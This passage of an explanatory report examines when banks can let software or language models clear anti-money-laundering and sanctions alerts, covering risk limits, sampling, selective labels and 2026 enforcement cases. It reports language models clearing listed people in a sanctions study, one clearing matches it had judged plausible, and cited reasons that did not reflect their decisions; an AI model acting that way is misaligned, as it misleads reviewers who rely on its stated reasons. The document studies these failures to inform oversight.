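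All these methods assume that future cases resemble past ones. Technically, they assume exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their joint probability. Criminals change their methods and banks launch new products, so this condition never holds exactly. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that past data alone cannot establish the risk of today's cases. Nobody has seen today's outcomes yet, so the same history is consistent with every case the system approves today being harmless or every one being fraudulent. The bank therefore has to assume some limit on how fast conditions change.

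Deng's method adds an allowance for change that grows with the age of the evidence. In a test on e-commerce payments with simulated audits, the bank's limit on fraud among approved payments was 2%. Assuming no change, the system could decide 84% of payments automatically. That share fell to 53% if the fraud rate could rise by 0.02 percentage points a day, and to zero at 0.1 points a day. But on synthetic account applications, even the largest allowance tested barely reduced automation from 99%. How much a bank may clear therefore depends partly on how much change it assumes. The bank has to defend that assumption, and there is no standard value it can use.

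### Cases unlike any before

A model can give a very low risk score to a case unlike any in its training data. Suppose a bank trains its model on shops and restaurants, and the model learns that risk falls as the share of cash falls. The bank then takes on its first online payment company, which handles no cash. The company's alerts get lower scores than any restaurant's, although none of the training data came from a business like it. The score depends on how far a case lies from the boundary between harmless and suspicious, and a case can be far from that boundary because it is far from all the training data. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction for Temporal Graph Neural Networks* (2025), which includes a money laundering case study, warns that a model's confidence may be unreliable on unfamiliar data.

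A novelty check measures this separately. It might measure how far a new alert lies from the 50 most similar alerts with known outcomes, and defer the alert if that distance is greater than it was for 99% of past alerts. The payment company would fail that check however low its score. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) argues for a similar option to abstain in engineering, because a valid prediction range can become too wide to use once conditions change. But a novelty check detects only differences that appear in the data, so it won't catch a money mule whose account looks just like a student's.

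Missing data needs another check, because software usually puts a number into an empty field before the model sees it. Shahbazi and colleagues entered zero for the average payment of accounts that had no payments. *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods* (Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2023) used −3 on a scale whose lowest real value was about −2.9, which makes an empty field easier to distinguish from a small payment. Neither method shows whether an account had no cash deposits or its deposits failed to load. To find out, the bank has to compare the number of transactions the model received with the number the payment system sent, before any software fills the gaps.

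### Tests of triage models

Banks were considering models for alert triage well before modern language models. In *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs*, Eddin, Bono and colleagues (2021) used about half a million alerted transfers from a real bank. Their model, which used each account's payment history and connections to other accounts, removed 80% of the false positives and still detected over 90% of the accounts involved in SARs. At the hypothetical bank, a similar result would clear 7,840 harmless alerts a month and up to 20 that matter. Although the overall result is impressive, the miss rate among cleared alerts could be as high as 0.25%, four times the limit.

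In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) applied language models, the technology behind chatbots, to the same task. Their system gives the model a package of evidence on each alert, including transactions, customer details and policy documents, and requires it to cite an item for each claim. A separate program rejects citations to items that don't exist and amounts that don't match. The system then changes a few facts and runs the model again to check whether its decision changes as it should.

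In the table, precision is the share of escalated alerts that were suspicious, and recall is the share of suspicious alerts that the system escalated. The last column shows the results of a test of the model's reasons.

| Method in Torres and colleagues | Precision | Recall | Evidence-removal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.18 | 0.78 | – |
| Machine learning on account data | 0.42 | 0.66 | – |
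| Machine learning on payment networks | 0.46 | 0.71 | – |
| Language model alone | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Language model with evidence | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Full system | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The full system did best overall, but its recall was 0.75, meaning it failed to escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts. Some of those may have gone into a middle category for continued monitoring instead of being dismissed, but the paper doesn't report how many. The system may help reviewers decide what to read first, but its recall is far too low for clearing alerts without human review.

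The labels were also simulated. The paper's two main sources are SynthAML and AMLSim. Jensen and colleagues built SynthAML by fitting a statistical model to alerts from the Danish bank Spar Nord and using it to generate 20,000 artificial alerts. The model generated the outcomes too, so no investigator judged these alerts. AMLSim is a simulator that plants laundering patterns among artificial payments. Torres and colleagues converted the labels from both sources into decisions to dismiss, monitor or escalate, and wrote the policy documents themselves.

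It is hard to see how SynthAML could have supported such good results. It records only the time, direction, type and size of each transaction, with nothing about the customer or the other party, yet Torres and colleagues mention the main counterparties as an input to their case summaries. Jensen and colleagues found that their best model, trained and tested on the synthetic data, ranked a reported alert above a dismissed one only 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. If 17% of alerts deserve escalation, as in SynthAML, the full system's precision and recall would imply roughly 80% on the same measure. The better results may come from AMLSim, but the results table doesn't separate the two sources. The paper is reasonable evidence that a language model works better when given checked facts than when left to write freely, but a bank can learn little from it about how many cases the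 model would miss on real alerts.

### Whether a language model's reasons can be trusted

A language model can also give reasons and a confidence estimate, which makes its decisions look easier to check. Torres and colleagues tested the reasons by removing an important piece of evidence that the model had cited and running it again. A model that had used the evidence should stop citing it and adjust its decision. When the model had evidence but not the extra checks, 96% of its citations pointed to real items, but it scored only 0.57 on this test. A reviewer could look up every citation, find that nearly all were real, and still not know which evidence the decision was based on.

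Huyut found a clearer mismatch in sanctions screening. Huyut gave three mid-sized open models a written policy and asked them to decide whether each customer was the person on the list. They could clear a match only if the date of birth conflicted with every listed date or the name was clearly different. Minor date errors, such as a swapped day and month, did not count as conflicts. For comparison, a simple rule escalated every match unless the dates conflicted.

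The models saved a lot of work by escalating between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent customers per 1,000 screened, against 24.4 for the rule. They also appeared to pass a safety test that Huyut had set in advance, until Huyut discovered that 21 of the fictional customers had the wrong dates. Without those customers, all three models failed the test. They cleared 1.6% to 2.2% of the listed people who had raised an alert, whereas the rule missed nobody.

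DeepSeek's model missed 21 people, and in 18 of those cases it wrongly described the dates as conflicting. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), a public benchmark for linking records of sanctioned people, had already shown language models making this error, according to Huyut. Qwen's model missed 24 people, and in 17 of those cases it correctly judged that the name and date could belong to the listed person but cleared the match anyway. Software can catch that contradiction by comparing the model's findings with its decision. It can't catch DeepSeek's mistake that way, because the decision was consistent with the false finding, but it can compare the dates itself. Huyut would therefore leave dates to a rule and use the model only for names. Larger models, or the same ones with step-by-step reasoning switched on, might do better.

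Neither study shows whether a language model's stated confidence is calibrated. Torres and colleagues asked their model for a calibrated confidence but didn't report how often it was right at each level, and Huyut's models gave categories instead of probabilities. A bank would have to build its own calibration table from real alerts. Even if a model were right 99% of the time when it said it was 99% sure, its 1% error rate would be 16 times the limit of 0.0625%.

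### A name match with no date of birth

Suppose a man called Ahmed Hassan applies for an account, and the sanctions list includes someone with the same name. His file has no date of birth. Matches on such a common name have almost always been false, so the model gives this one a one-in-a-million probability of being true. That is below even the limit of one in 160,000 that applied when a miss cost $5 million, so the cost rule alone would clear the match.

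The bank should still defer the case, however low the score. The score is low because the name is common, and nothing in the file distinguishes this customer from the man on the list. Most of the past matches behind that score probably had a date of birth, so they are poor evidence about a file without one. Banks normally collect the date from every customer, so a blank suggests that something went wrong when this one applied. If blanks led to clearance, a person under sanctions would also have good reason to leave the field empty.

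When the model defers a case because the customer's file has no date, the system can ask the customer for a document, keep the account closed until it arrives, and then compare the dates by a fixed rule. If the list entry has no date, a reviewer can look for a place of birth or a passport number. If nothing settles the match, it stays unresolved and the reviewer escalates it.

Huyut used only list entries with at least one date of birth, so the study doesn't show how language models handle a blank. A placeholder date may be more dangerous than a blank. If the bank's software enters 1 January 1900 for an unknown date of birth, that date will conflict with almost every date on the list, and a rule that clears customers when the dates conflict will clear this one. The missing-data check must recognise such placeholders and treat them as blanks before the rule or the model is applied.

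## Counting the cases that automatic clearing misses

To check a model's probabilities, a bank has to know which past alerts deserved escalation. But it only has a record of its staff's decisions, some of which were wrong.

### What the labels record

A triage model learns from labels, which are the answers it should have given on past alerts. The label usually comes from a reviewer who closed the alert or an investigator who filed a SAR, and neither established whether anyone had committed a crime. *AMLgentex* (2025), which describes a tool for simulating money laundering data, points out that the transactions a bank reports are not always laundering.

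For automatic clearing, the more dangerous error is when a reviewer closes an alert about a criminal. The alert enters the training data as harmless, and the model learns to give similar alerts low scores. Such errors also tend to cluster. *AMLgentex*, for example, can simulate wrong labels for accounts in a particular laundering pattern. If a bank's reviewers have never learned to recognise a pattern, they will close most of the alerts it causes. The model will then score those alerts as safe, and testing it against the same reviewers' decisions will not reveal the mistake.

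Labels can also change meaning when they are prepared for a model. Eddin and colleagues, whose triage model removed 80% of false positives, had data on which transfers were part of a SAR but wanted to score accounts, so they marked both accounts in such a transfer as suspicious on the day it took place. Under that rule, a fraud victim who paid a money mule counts as suspicious along with the mule. Labels also arrive late because investigations take time. When the researchers simulated delays of 1 to 30 days, the model found fewer of the suspicious accounts as the delay grew.

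Some SARs were never very useful. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, suggests in *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* that members grade their old SARs and separate the useful ones from those they filed defensively. It adds that a new system need not detect everything that banks used to consider suspicious. That is reasonable, but a bank could use it to excuse almost any missed case, so it should grade its old SARs before anyone knows which ones the model would have missed.

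### Outcomes that nobody observes

Better labels would still leave some outcomes unobserved. In *The Selective Labels Problem*, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) describe judges' bail decisions. A researcher can find out whether a released defendant later failed to appear in court, but not what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The judges' decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe, and those outcomes are not a random sample.

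D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same problem at a company that made small loans. If a model would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the repayment data showed which of them was right, but there was no such data for loans the officer had refused and the model would have approved, because those loans were never made.

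An alert's outcome becomes known only if a reviewer escalates it. Old records can therefore show whether a model would clear alerts that reviewers escalated. They don't show the outcomes of alerts that reviewers closed and the model would also clear, which are the great majority of alerts.

Suppose that 10 of the 6,000 alerts that the hypothetical bank wants to clear automatically each month deserve escalation, and that reviewers catch eight of them. The old records then show only eight of the ten cases that the model would miss. Once automatic clearing starts, nobody escalates any of the 6,000 alerts, so the bank misses all ten cases instead of two, and its new records show none. If the bank trains its next model on these records, that model will rate these alerts as even safer than before.

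Statistics can only partly fix this. D'Amour explains one approach, which is to calculate a range by assuming first that every unknown outcome was good and then that every one was bad. Suppose reviewers escalated 308 of the 6,000 alerts, and 300 of those were harmless. The other 5,692 have unknown outcomes, so the share of alerts that deserved escalation could be anything from 0.13% to 95%.

A narrower answer requires assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact estimates by assuming that, among cases with the same recorded data, the human's decision is unrelated to the outcome. This assumption fails if a reviewer phoned the customer's branch and learned something that was never recorded. The method also requires that similar cases sometimes get different decisions, so that some outcomes are known for each kind of case.

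*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this second assumption is unreasonable where experts always decide the same way. It proposes using the experts' decisions as labels in those cases. A bank can't do that if it is trying to find out whether its reviewers consistently overlook something. Automatic clearing makes the problem worse, because the chance that anyone reviews a cleared alert drops to zero. The bank can fix this by having people review a random sample of cleared alerts.

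### Running the model silently

Some evidence is much easier to collect before the system clears anything. In a silent run, the bank fixes the model and its threshold, and the system records which new alerts it would have cleared. Reviewers handle all the alerts as usual, but they must not see these records or the scores, because investigators at one European bank put less effort into cases that a model had scored low.

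When the investigations are finished, the bank looks for alerts that the model would have cleared but the reviewers escalated. An experienced investigator reads each one and decides whether it was a real miss. At the hypothetical bank, a three-month run would produce 24 such misses, enough to show whether they share a feature, such as new customers or one payment type. A silent run also tests the model on data as it arrives, with late and empty fields, whereas old records may contain later corrections.

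The Wolfsberg Group prefers trials on historical data to running an old and a new monitoring system side by side, which it calls an artefact of less advanced testing. Its statement is mainly about systems that raise alerts, though, and investigators read those alerts. If a system wrongly closes an alert, probably nobody will ever notice, so a few months of side-by-side comparison are more useful for systems that close alerts. Neither method finds the cases that the reviewers also missed, and the Wolfsberg Group defines recall in terms of known cases.

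### Testing just below the threshold

Banks already have a way to test their alert thresholds. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), an enforcement action against U.S. Bank, describes how the bank sampled alerts just below its thresholds, which it did not normally investigate. Investigators reviewed them to judge whether the thresholds were too high. In November 2011, the bank's staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed this way in the past year had led to a SAR. The bank stopped the testing in April 2012.

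A bank can test automatic clearing in a similar way, by reviewing the alerts that the model only just cleared. If the model ranks alerts correctly, these are the riskiest of the alerts it cleared, and reviewing a few hundred may be enough to show that the threshold is too high.

Even if those alerts turn out to be harmless, the rest of the class is safe only if risk falls with the score, and it doesn't always. The US securities regulator SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) concerns the broker Merrill Lynch, which used the monitoring system of its parent, Bank of America. The system grouped related alerts, and investigators looked only at groups that scored 20 points or more. Regular sampling was used to estimate the "SAR yield", the share of groups that would have required a SAR if someone had investigated them. Some groups below 20 points had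 higher yields than groups above it. Just below 20 points, the yield was 38% to 45%, according to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026).

### Random quality samples

A quality sample is a random selection of automatically cleared alerts that people review afterwards. The procedure is simple, but small shortcuts can invalidate the results.

1. The system lists every alert it cleared that month.
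2. Software draws the sample, and nobody may swap a tedious alert for an easier one.
3. The sampled alerts join the reviewers' ordinary queue, with nothing to show that the system has already cleared them.
4. Reviewers examine them as fully as any other alert and escalate them if necessary.
5. The bank counts the cases that should not have been cleared and looks for similar alerts in the rest of the class.

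Targeted checks find only the faults that somebody thought to look for. Suppose that after a software update, payments from one region reach the model without the name of the destination country, and all the resulting alerts get scores near zero. A test of alerts just below the threshold would miss them because their scores are much lower. If they make up 5% of the cleared alerts, a random sample of 500 cleared alerts will contain about 25 of them, and a careful reviewer will notice the empty field. The bank can discover the fault this way even if none of the 25 involves a crime.

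Random sampling is an inefficient way to find crime, since nearly all the sampled alerts are harmless. A bank can sample some alerts more heavily and still estimate the total number of misses, as long as every alert keeps a known chance of selection. It might take 300 of the 1,000 alerts nearest the threshold and 200 of the other 5,000. To estimate the total correctly, the bank then counts each miss in the first sample as about 3.3 misses and each miss in the second as 25.

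Some activity never raises an alert, as happened at Starling, so a sample of cleared alerts cannot include it. Finding it requires a separate sample of customers and payments without alerts.

### Cases that the reviewers overlook too

A quality sample counts only the misses that reviewers recognise. Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. When a trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

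One way to measure thoroughness is blind second review, in which another person gets the same alert without knowing what the first reviewer decided. Suppose Ana and Ben both review 2,400 ordinary alerts. Ana finds 40 cases that matter and Ben finds 36, including 30 that Ana also found. Ana found 30 of Ben's 36, so her catch rate is about 83%. If her 40 cases are 83% of the total, there were 48, and together they found 46.

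This calculation assumes that Ana's chance of spotting a case doesn't depend on whether Ben spots it. They have probably had the same training and find the same cases difficult, so the real number is likely to be higher than 48. They also worked on ordinary alerts, because the cleared ones contain too few cases for such a comparison. Cases with low scores presumably look more innocent, so reviewers may catch fewer of them.

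The bank can also seed the reviewers' queue with old cases whose outcomes are established, after changing the names and dates. If reviewers catch 80 of 100, their catch rate is about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 87%. The bank can run the same cases through the model to see how many it would clear. Someone has to track the seeded cases so that none ends up in a real SAR. The main weakness is that every seeded case is one that somebody once caught, so the test gives little evidence about kinds of crime that the bank has never recognised.

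### How many clean reviews are enough

Suppose reviewers check 500 cleared alerts and find no missed cases. The true rate might be zero, or the bank might have been lucky. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, addressed the same question for surgeons who reported operations without complications. They recommended a formula, now known as the rule of three, for the highest rate that is still plausible:

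**upper 95% limit ≈ 3/n**

In this calculation, n is the number of cases reviewed, none of which had a bad outcome, and it should be more than 30. If the true rate of bad outcomes is p, the chance of finding none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than this, n cases would all be free of bad outcomes less than 5% of the time.

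After 500 clean reviews, the limit is 0.6%, almost ten times the 0.0625% that the cost rule allowed when a miss cost $50,000. Reaching 0.0625% takes 3/0.000625, or 4,800 clean reviews, or 6,000 if reviewers catch only 80% of missed cases. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that the 3/n rule is no longer as simple once an event has occurred, but the bank can still calculate the limit from the same kind of probabilities.

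| Missed cases found | Upper 95% limit | Reviews needed if reviewers catch all | Reviews needed if they catch 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 4,800 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 7,600 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 10,100 | 12,600 |

At 500 reviews a month, 4,800 reviews take almost ten months and 6,000 take a year. Cost is a smaller obstacle than time, because 500 reviews at $25 each cost $12,500 a month, while clearing 6,000 alerts saves $150,000.

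A silent run is much faster, because reviewers still look at all 6,000 alerts that the model would clear. One month could provide the whole sample if the ordinary reviews are careful enough. In the earlier example, the class would fail because reviewers would find eight cases. The bank would have to narrow the class and test it again on new alerts, because any class looks safe on old alerts if someone has drawn its boundaries around the known misses.

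A safe class can also fail this test. If its true miss rate is 0.03%, about half the limit, the chance of 4,800 clean reviews is only 24%. Even at a rate of 0.01%, the chance is 62%. A bank that expects a few misses should plan a larger sample and decide in advance how many misses it will accept. If it keeps reviewing until the result falls below the limit, the class gets many chances to pass by luck, and the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

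The result also applies only to the group that the bank sampled. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, says the rule can be applied to a subgroup, such as patients of one age or sex, by using the number of patients in that subgroup. Similarly, 4,800 clean reviews across a whole class don't show that its new customers are safe. If new customers account for 1,000 cleared alerts a month, people would have to review all of them for nearly five months to reach 4,800.

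To show that a class meets the limit of one in 160,000, which applied when a miss cost $5 million, the bank would need 480,000 clean reviews, which would take 80 years at 500 a month. Reviewing all 6,000 cleared alerts every month would still take more than six years, and would leave nothing for the system to clear without review. The bank therefore can't certify such a class by sampling alone. It needs a reason for clearing that it can check in each case, such as a verified passport whose date of birth conflicts with every date on the sanctions list. It can test separately how often passport checks and listed dates are wrong.

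### Why a result expires

A sample describes only the alerts the bank had when the sample was taken. In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), US bank regulators recommend checking whether a model still works as products, activities, clients and market conditions change. The guidance is not enforceable and excludes generative AI, including language models, but the reason for checking applies to any model.

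If the hypothetical bank introduces instant payments abroad, none of its 4,800 reviews will cover an alert on such a payment. If it buys a smaller bank, it gets customers whose normal behaviour the model has never learned. The sample is also partly out of date by the time it is complete, because its oldest reviews are almost ten months old.

Continued sampling detects large changes fairly quickly. If the share of cleared alerts that matter jumps to 0.25%, four times the limit, and reviewers catch 80% of them, a monthly sample of 500 has a 63% chance of finding at least one miss in the first month. If the share rises only to 0.1%, which is still too high, the chance is 33%. A single miss should therefore prompt a closer look, even if the total for the year remains acceptable.

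Criminals also stop or try something else when a bank questions them or closes their accounts, while those who go unnoticed can continue. Over time, more of the remaining crime will be behaviour that the system clears, even if nobody has worked out how the model decides, and some people will try to. Reviewing a random sample of cleared alerts helps because it leaves no type of cleared alert completely exempt from human review.

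The Wolfsberg Group complains that overlapping internal checks can delay new monitoring models by months while criminal methods change. It argues that an imperfect model may be worth running if it finds crime that the bank would otherwise have missed. That is a good argument for models that add alerts, but it is weaker for automatic clearing, because people continue to review the alerts if approval is late.

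An approval to clear a class should therefore have an end date. Alerts from a new product should stay with reviewers until enough of them have known outcomes. A retrained model needs a new test because it may not clear the same alerts as the old one.

### Measuring people the same way

A supporter of automatic clearing could object that human reviewers don't have to produce 4,800 clean results. At the hypothetical bank, 200 alerts a month should be escalated. If reviewers catch 80% of these, they wrongly close the other 40. That is about 0.4% of the alerts they close, more than six times the limit for the model.

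The objection is fair, but it supports checking people more than it supports trusting the model. By the cost rule, a second $25 review of the alerts that people close would be worthwhile if it caught just one in eight of the remaining cases. The bank can find out whether it would catch that many by adding alerts that reviewers have closed to the same blind sample. A triage model that has learned from reviewers' decisions relies heavily on their judgement, and the Federal Reserve guidance also says that comparing results with real outcomes helps to evaluate expert judgement when a model's design relies on it.

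There is still reason to want stronger evidence before letting a model clear alerts. If a reviewer wrongly closes an alert on a customer, a colleague may get the next one and notice the problem. A model will probably repeat the mistake on each of that customer's alerts, and on every similar customer at once.

The share of cases that reviewers miss also affects what the bank can conclude about the model. If the bank finds through blind review and seeded cases that reviewers catch only half of the cases that matter, it needs 9,600 clean reviews to support the 0.0625% limit, which is more than the 6,000 reviews that monthly samples of 500 provide in a year.

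## Two banks whose systems cleared too much

In 2026, US authorities acted against two banks whose software had kept alerts from reaching investigators. At Community Federal Savings Bank in Woodhaven, New York, a triage system closed the alerts. At Bank of America, alerts went uninvestigated unless a customer collected enough points. The two cases show in some detail how automatic clearing fails, but they can't show how often, because authorities don't publish orders about systems that work.

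### Community Federal's triage system

In May, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, announced an order against Community Federal, which the bank had accepted without admitting or denying the findings. According to the *Consent Order*, the bank had expanded its payment processing substantially for its size since 2020, but its controls had not kept up. It handled large volumes of wires and of transfers over ACH, the American network for batch payments, and some of these payments crossed borders and involved foreign financial institutions.

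The OCC found that the bank had not adequately tuned its alert thresholds to the new business and its risks. It also found several deficiencies in the "logic, data, and methodology" of the automated system that then triaged the alerts. As a result, the system closed "a very high percentage of all ingested alerts", including alerts that it should have escalated.

Failures at successive stages compound. Suppose a bank's thresholds raise alerts on 70% of suspicious activity, and its triage system escalates 70% of those alerts. Reviewers then see only 49% of the suspicious activity, and sampling the closed alerts can uncover only the 21% that the triage system wrongly closed.

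The OCC did not publish the percentage of alerts that the system closed, and a high percentage would not prove the system was faulty. At the hypothetical bank, where 98% of alerts are harmless, a perfect system would close 98% of them. The damaging finding is that Community Federal's system closed alerts that deserved escalation. The order doesn't include the number of those alerts, so nobody can calculate a miss rate from it.

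The order also does not explain what was wrong with the logic, data and methodology. A flaw in the logic might be a rule that closes every alert below a fixed amount, and a flaw in the data might be a missing country code. The OCC did find that the bank did not understand what some of its payment customers did or why they made their transactions, and that it had sometimes failed even to determine whether it held accounts for foreign banks. These gaps probably contributed to the problems, because without that information neither a reviewer nor a triage system, even one with a better model, can tell whether a large transfer abroad is normal for the customer.

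The bank's internal auditor missed the weaknesses in the compliance program and did not effectively test its high-risk areas. Reviewing a random sample of 500 closed alerts could have exposed a serious problem. If 2% of the closed alerts deserved escalation and reviewers could recognise 80% of those, they would have found about eight in the sample.

The OCC ordered a look-back, an independent consultant's review of past activity to find SARs that the bank should have filed. The OCC must approve the consultant, the method and the period covered before the work starts, and it can extend the review afterwards. The consultant also checks the SARs the bank did file. If the bank rejects a recommendation to file, the consultant's report must list the case and the bank's reasons. A look-back can correct the record, but it comes far too late for an investigator who could have used the SAR within the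 normal 30 days.

The order requires the bank to handle alerts effectively and on time, to consider what it knows about the customer when it does so, and to have controls that still work when it launches a new product. It doesn't mention AI or forbid the bank to close alerts automatically. It imposes no fine, though the OCC kept the right to seek one.

### Bank of America's 20-point threshold

The action against Bank of America was far larger. On October 13, 2026, FinCEN imposed a penalty of $1.2 billion. The OCC imposed its largest penalty ever, $750 million, which counts towards the $1.2 billion. The bank also agreed to a separate $11.6 million settlement with the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the Treasury that enforces sanctions. The bank admitted willful violations between January 2018 and July 2025 in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026).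 In this kind of case, "willful" includes reckless disregard, so FinCEN did not have to show that anyone knew the conduct was illegal.

Event Processor, the monitoring system that the bank shared with Merrill Lynch, generally opened a case only when a customer's group of alerts reached 20 points within 13 months, according to Legal 500. No one investigated the alerts in the other groups, so in practice the system cleared them, although no one formally closed them. The 20-point threshold came from "stakeholder judgment" and stayed in place until December 2023.

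Internal tests repeatedly showed that some high-risk factors were worth only one point. If every alert on a customer is worth one point, a customer who triggers one every three weeks collects at most 19 points in 13 months, and no case opens. Each alert might look minor alone, but anyone who saw all 19 would probably want to know more.

Some customers were scored even lower. Crowley and Priamursky (2026), in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, report that the bank set the risk factors for structuring and cash machines to zero for certain exempt customers. The exemption was presumably from cash transaction reports, which US banks need not file on some established businesses. A business whose large deposits go unreported has no reason to split them, which gives the setting some logic but also makes any split deposits harder to explain and more worth reviewing. With a score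 of zero, these alerts could never add up to a case, however many there were.

The bank had evidence that the threshold was too high. Its validation reports repeatedly flagged the badly set weights and the SAR yields below the threshold, which reached 38% to 45%. Yet when the bank recalibrated the system in 2021, it lowered the risk weights overall. It framed the exercise around "case load reduction" and treated some loss of SARs as "permissible".

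Any bank that clears alerts accepts some loss of SARs, so the word "permissible" is not outrageous in itself. But for most of the period the bank had no objective limit on the rate of missed cases (false negatives), so managers could choose the workload they wanted and accept however many missed cases resulted. Under a limit of even 5%, a test result of 38% would have been a clear failure.

Under the cost rule, leaving these alerts uninvestigated amounted to putting a low value on a missed case. Suppose investigating a group of alerts costs $1,000, and investigators recognise 80% of the groups that need a SAR. At a yield of 40%, leaving the groups alone makes sense only if a miss costs less than 1,000/(0.8 × 0.4), or about $3,100. After the bank finally lowered the threshold, a look-back found nearly 8,900 missed SARs on almost $4 billion of activity. FinCEN's penalty alone comes to about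 $135,000 for each missed SAR, although it also covers other violations.

The bank expected the lower threshold to double the number of investigations and require about 750 more staff, which helps explain the delay. FinCEN found that management had focused on resources instead of fixing the problem, and that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2023, the head of financial crimes told a senior manager to repeat a test that had gone badly. The conclusion of the second test was that the system was "working as intended".

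Crowley and Priamursky, lawyers at Lowenstein Sandler, also cite the OCC's finding that between 2019 and 2023 the bank never escalated 18% to 44% of the suspicious activity that its system captured. This is alarming because there is separate evidence that many of the uninvestigated groups warranted a SAR. Without that evidence, leaving even 44% uninvestigated could be reasonable if "captured" activity means everything that raised an alert, since the proposal at the hypothetical bank is to clear 60% of alerts.

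For several years, subpoenas, police inquiries and other outside events prompted more than a third of the bank's investigations, which was another warning that needed no sampling. When a subpoena arrives for a customer whose alerts the system left alone, the bank can check whether those alerts should have led to an investigation. This check finds only some of the missed cases, because it depends on the police already being interested in the customer, but it doesn't depend on the bank's own reviewers.

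### One clearance, many payments

OFAC's settlement with Bank of America concerned an automatic rule that reused people's decisions. The bank's software chose the intermediary banks for cross-border payments from a vendor's directory. In March 2022, after new sanctions on Russia, the bank learned that the directory included blocked banks, which US institutions may not deal with. Mr. Sanctions' *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026), a specialist blog post, reports that 403 payments worth $14.3 million went to or through 35 blocked banks between February 2022 and March 2025.

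The bank was screening these payments, but they got through for three main reasons. Some went out before the bank had added a newly blocked institution to its filter. Analysts approved others because they mistook true matches for false positives. An "alert suppression rule" released still more by hiding any new alert that matched the exact criteria of one an analyst had already cleared. The account doesn't break down the 403 payments by cause, so the rule may have released most of them or only a few.

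A small example shows why such a rule is dangerous. Suppose a company sends ten payments through the same blocked bank, and each analyst has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing an alert. If a person reviews every payment and the bank stops the rest as soon as someone notices, an average of 0.25 payments get through. With the suppression rule, wrongly clearing the first payment also releases the other nine, so the average rises eightfold to two, even though the analysts' error rate is the same.

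This comparison makes the analysts look slightly better than they are, because in practice the second may read the first one's note and repeat the mistake. But when software reuses clearances, any error can become "a permanent rule without human intervention", as Crowley and Priamursky put it.

Random sampling would have been a poor way to find these payments. If there were 200 among a million suppressed alerts, a sample of 500 would have less than a 10% chance of including even one. Comparing the banks in the directory with the sanctions list, and cancelling every suppression that involved a newly blocked bank, would have been much quicker. Bank of America removed blocked banks from its directory in January 2023, but some of the payments came later. It ran only one narrow look-back and did not find the full extent of the problem until OFAC sent a subpoena in January 2025.

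Other sanctions failures came from delays in human review, not from the system clearing alerts. Even when a customer's name and date of birth both matched a sanctioned person exactly, the system ranked the alert as low or medium priority, so reviewers got to it late. While those alerts waited, three sanctioned people made 31 transactions. The bank corrected the ranking in February 2024, six months after someone first identified the fault.

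### What the cases count against

Crowley and Priamursky argue that if a system with readable rules can fail for nearly seven years, AI tools will carry even greater risks because their reasoning is harder to validate. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether Bank of America used AI, and they describe its systems as following fixed rules, so the case is evidence about AI only by analogy.

The analogy is weaker than it looks, because Bank of America's main problem was that it left the threshold unchanged after tests showed the system missed cases, not that people couldn't understand the system. A bank can run the same kind of test on a model that nobody can read, since the test only involves checking which alerts deserved escalation. But the lawyers have a point about faults such as the zero score for exempt customers. An auditor can find that zero by reading a list of rules, but in a machine-learning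 model the same fault may not appear as a single setting, and the bank will discover it only if its sample includes enough of those customers. A bank that uses such a model depends more on testing, so ignoring the results is worse.

The software's effect is also hard to separate from the banks' other problems. Community Federal had weak audits and too few compliance staff. At Bank of America, the OCC found that the anti-money-laundering compliance officer and staff lacked sufficient expertise, *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026) reports. It also found that the bank had known for years that it was failing to escalate potentially suspicious activity. The bank responded that it had invested billions of dollars in technology and assigned thousands of employees to fighting financial crime, according to KSAT's *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (2026).

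The bank also did not always act when its staff saw a problem. Legal 500 describes two online car auction businesses that received more than 680,000 money orders between October 2020 and May 2025, many just under the $3,000 at which a bank must identify the buyer. In 2022, compliance staff recommended closing one business's accounts. They cited more than 100 anti-money-laundering cases and could not establish where its money came from. The team that managed the relationship called it "a large and valued client", and the bank kept the accounts open under a plan to reduce the risk. Staff had reviewed this customer repeatedly, so more human review of alerts would not have changed the outcome.

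The two cases are strong evidence against letting software clear alerts when a bank has no written limit on misses and no obligation to act on a bad test result. They are also evidence against letting one person's clearance stand indefinitely. They provide little evidence about a narrow class of alerts that a bank has defined in advance, sampled at random and agreed to withdraw from automatic clearance if too many misses appear, because neither bank is known to have had one. The authorities' remedies are consistent with this reading. FinCEN required Bank of America to hire a consultant to assess whether its monitoring technology is effective, and wants the technology to remain under the bank's oversight. As the two law firms describe it, the order calls for better control of the technology but does not require a person to read every alert.

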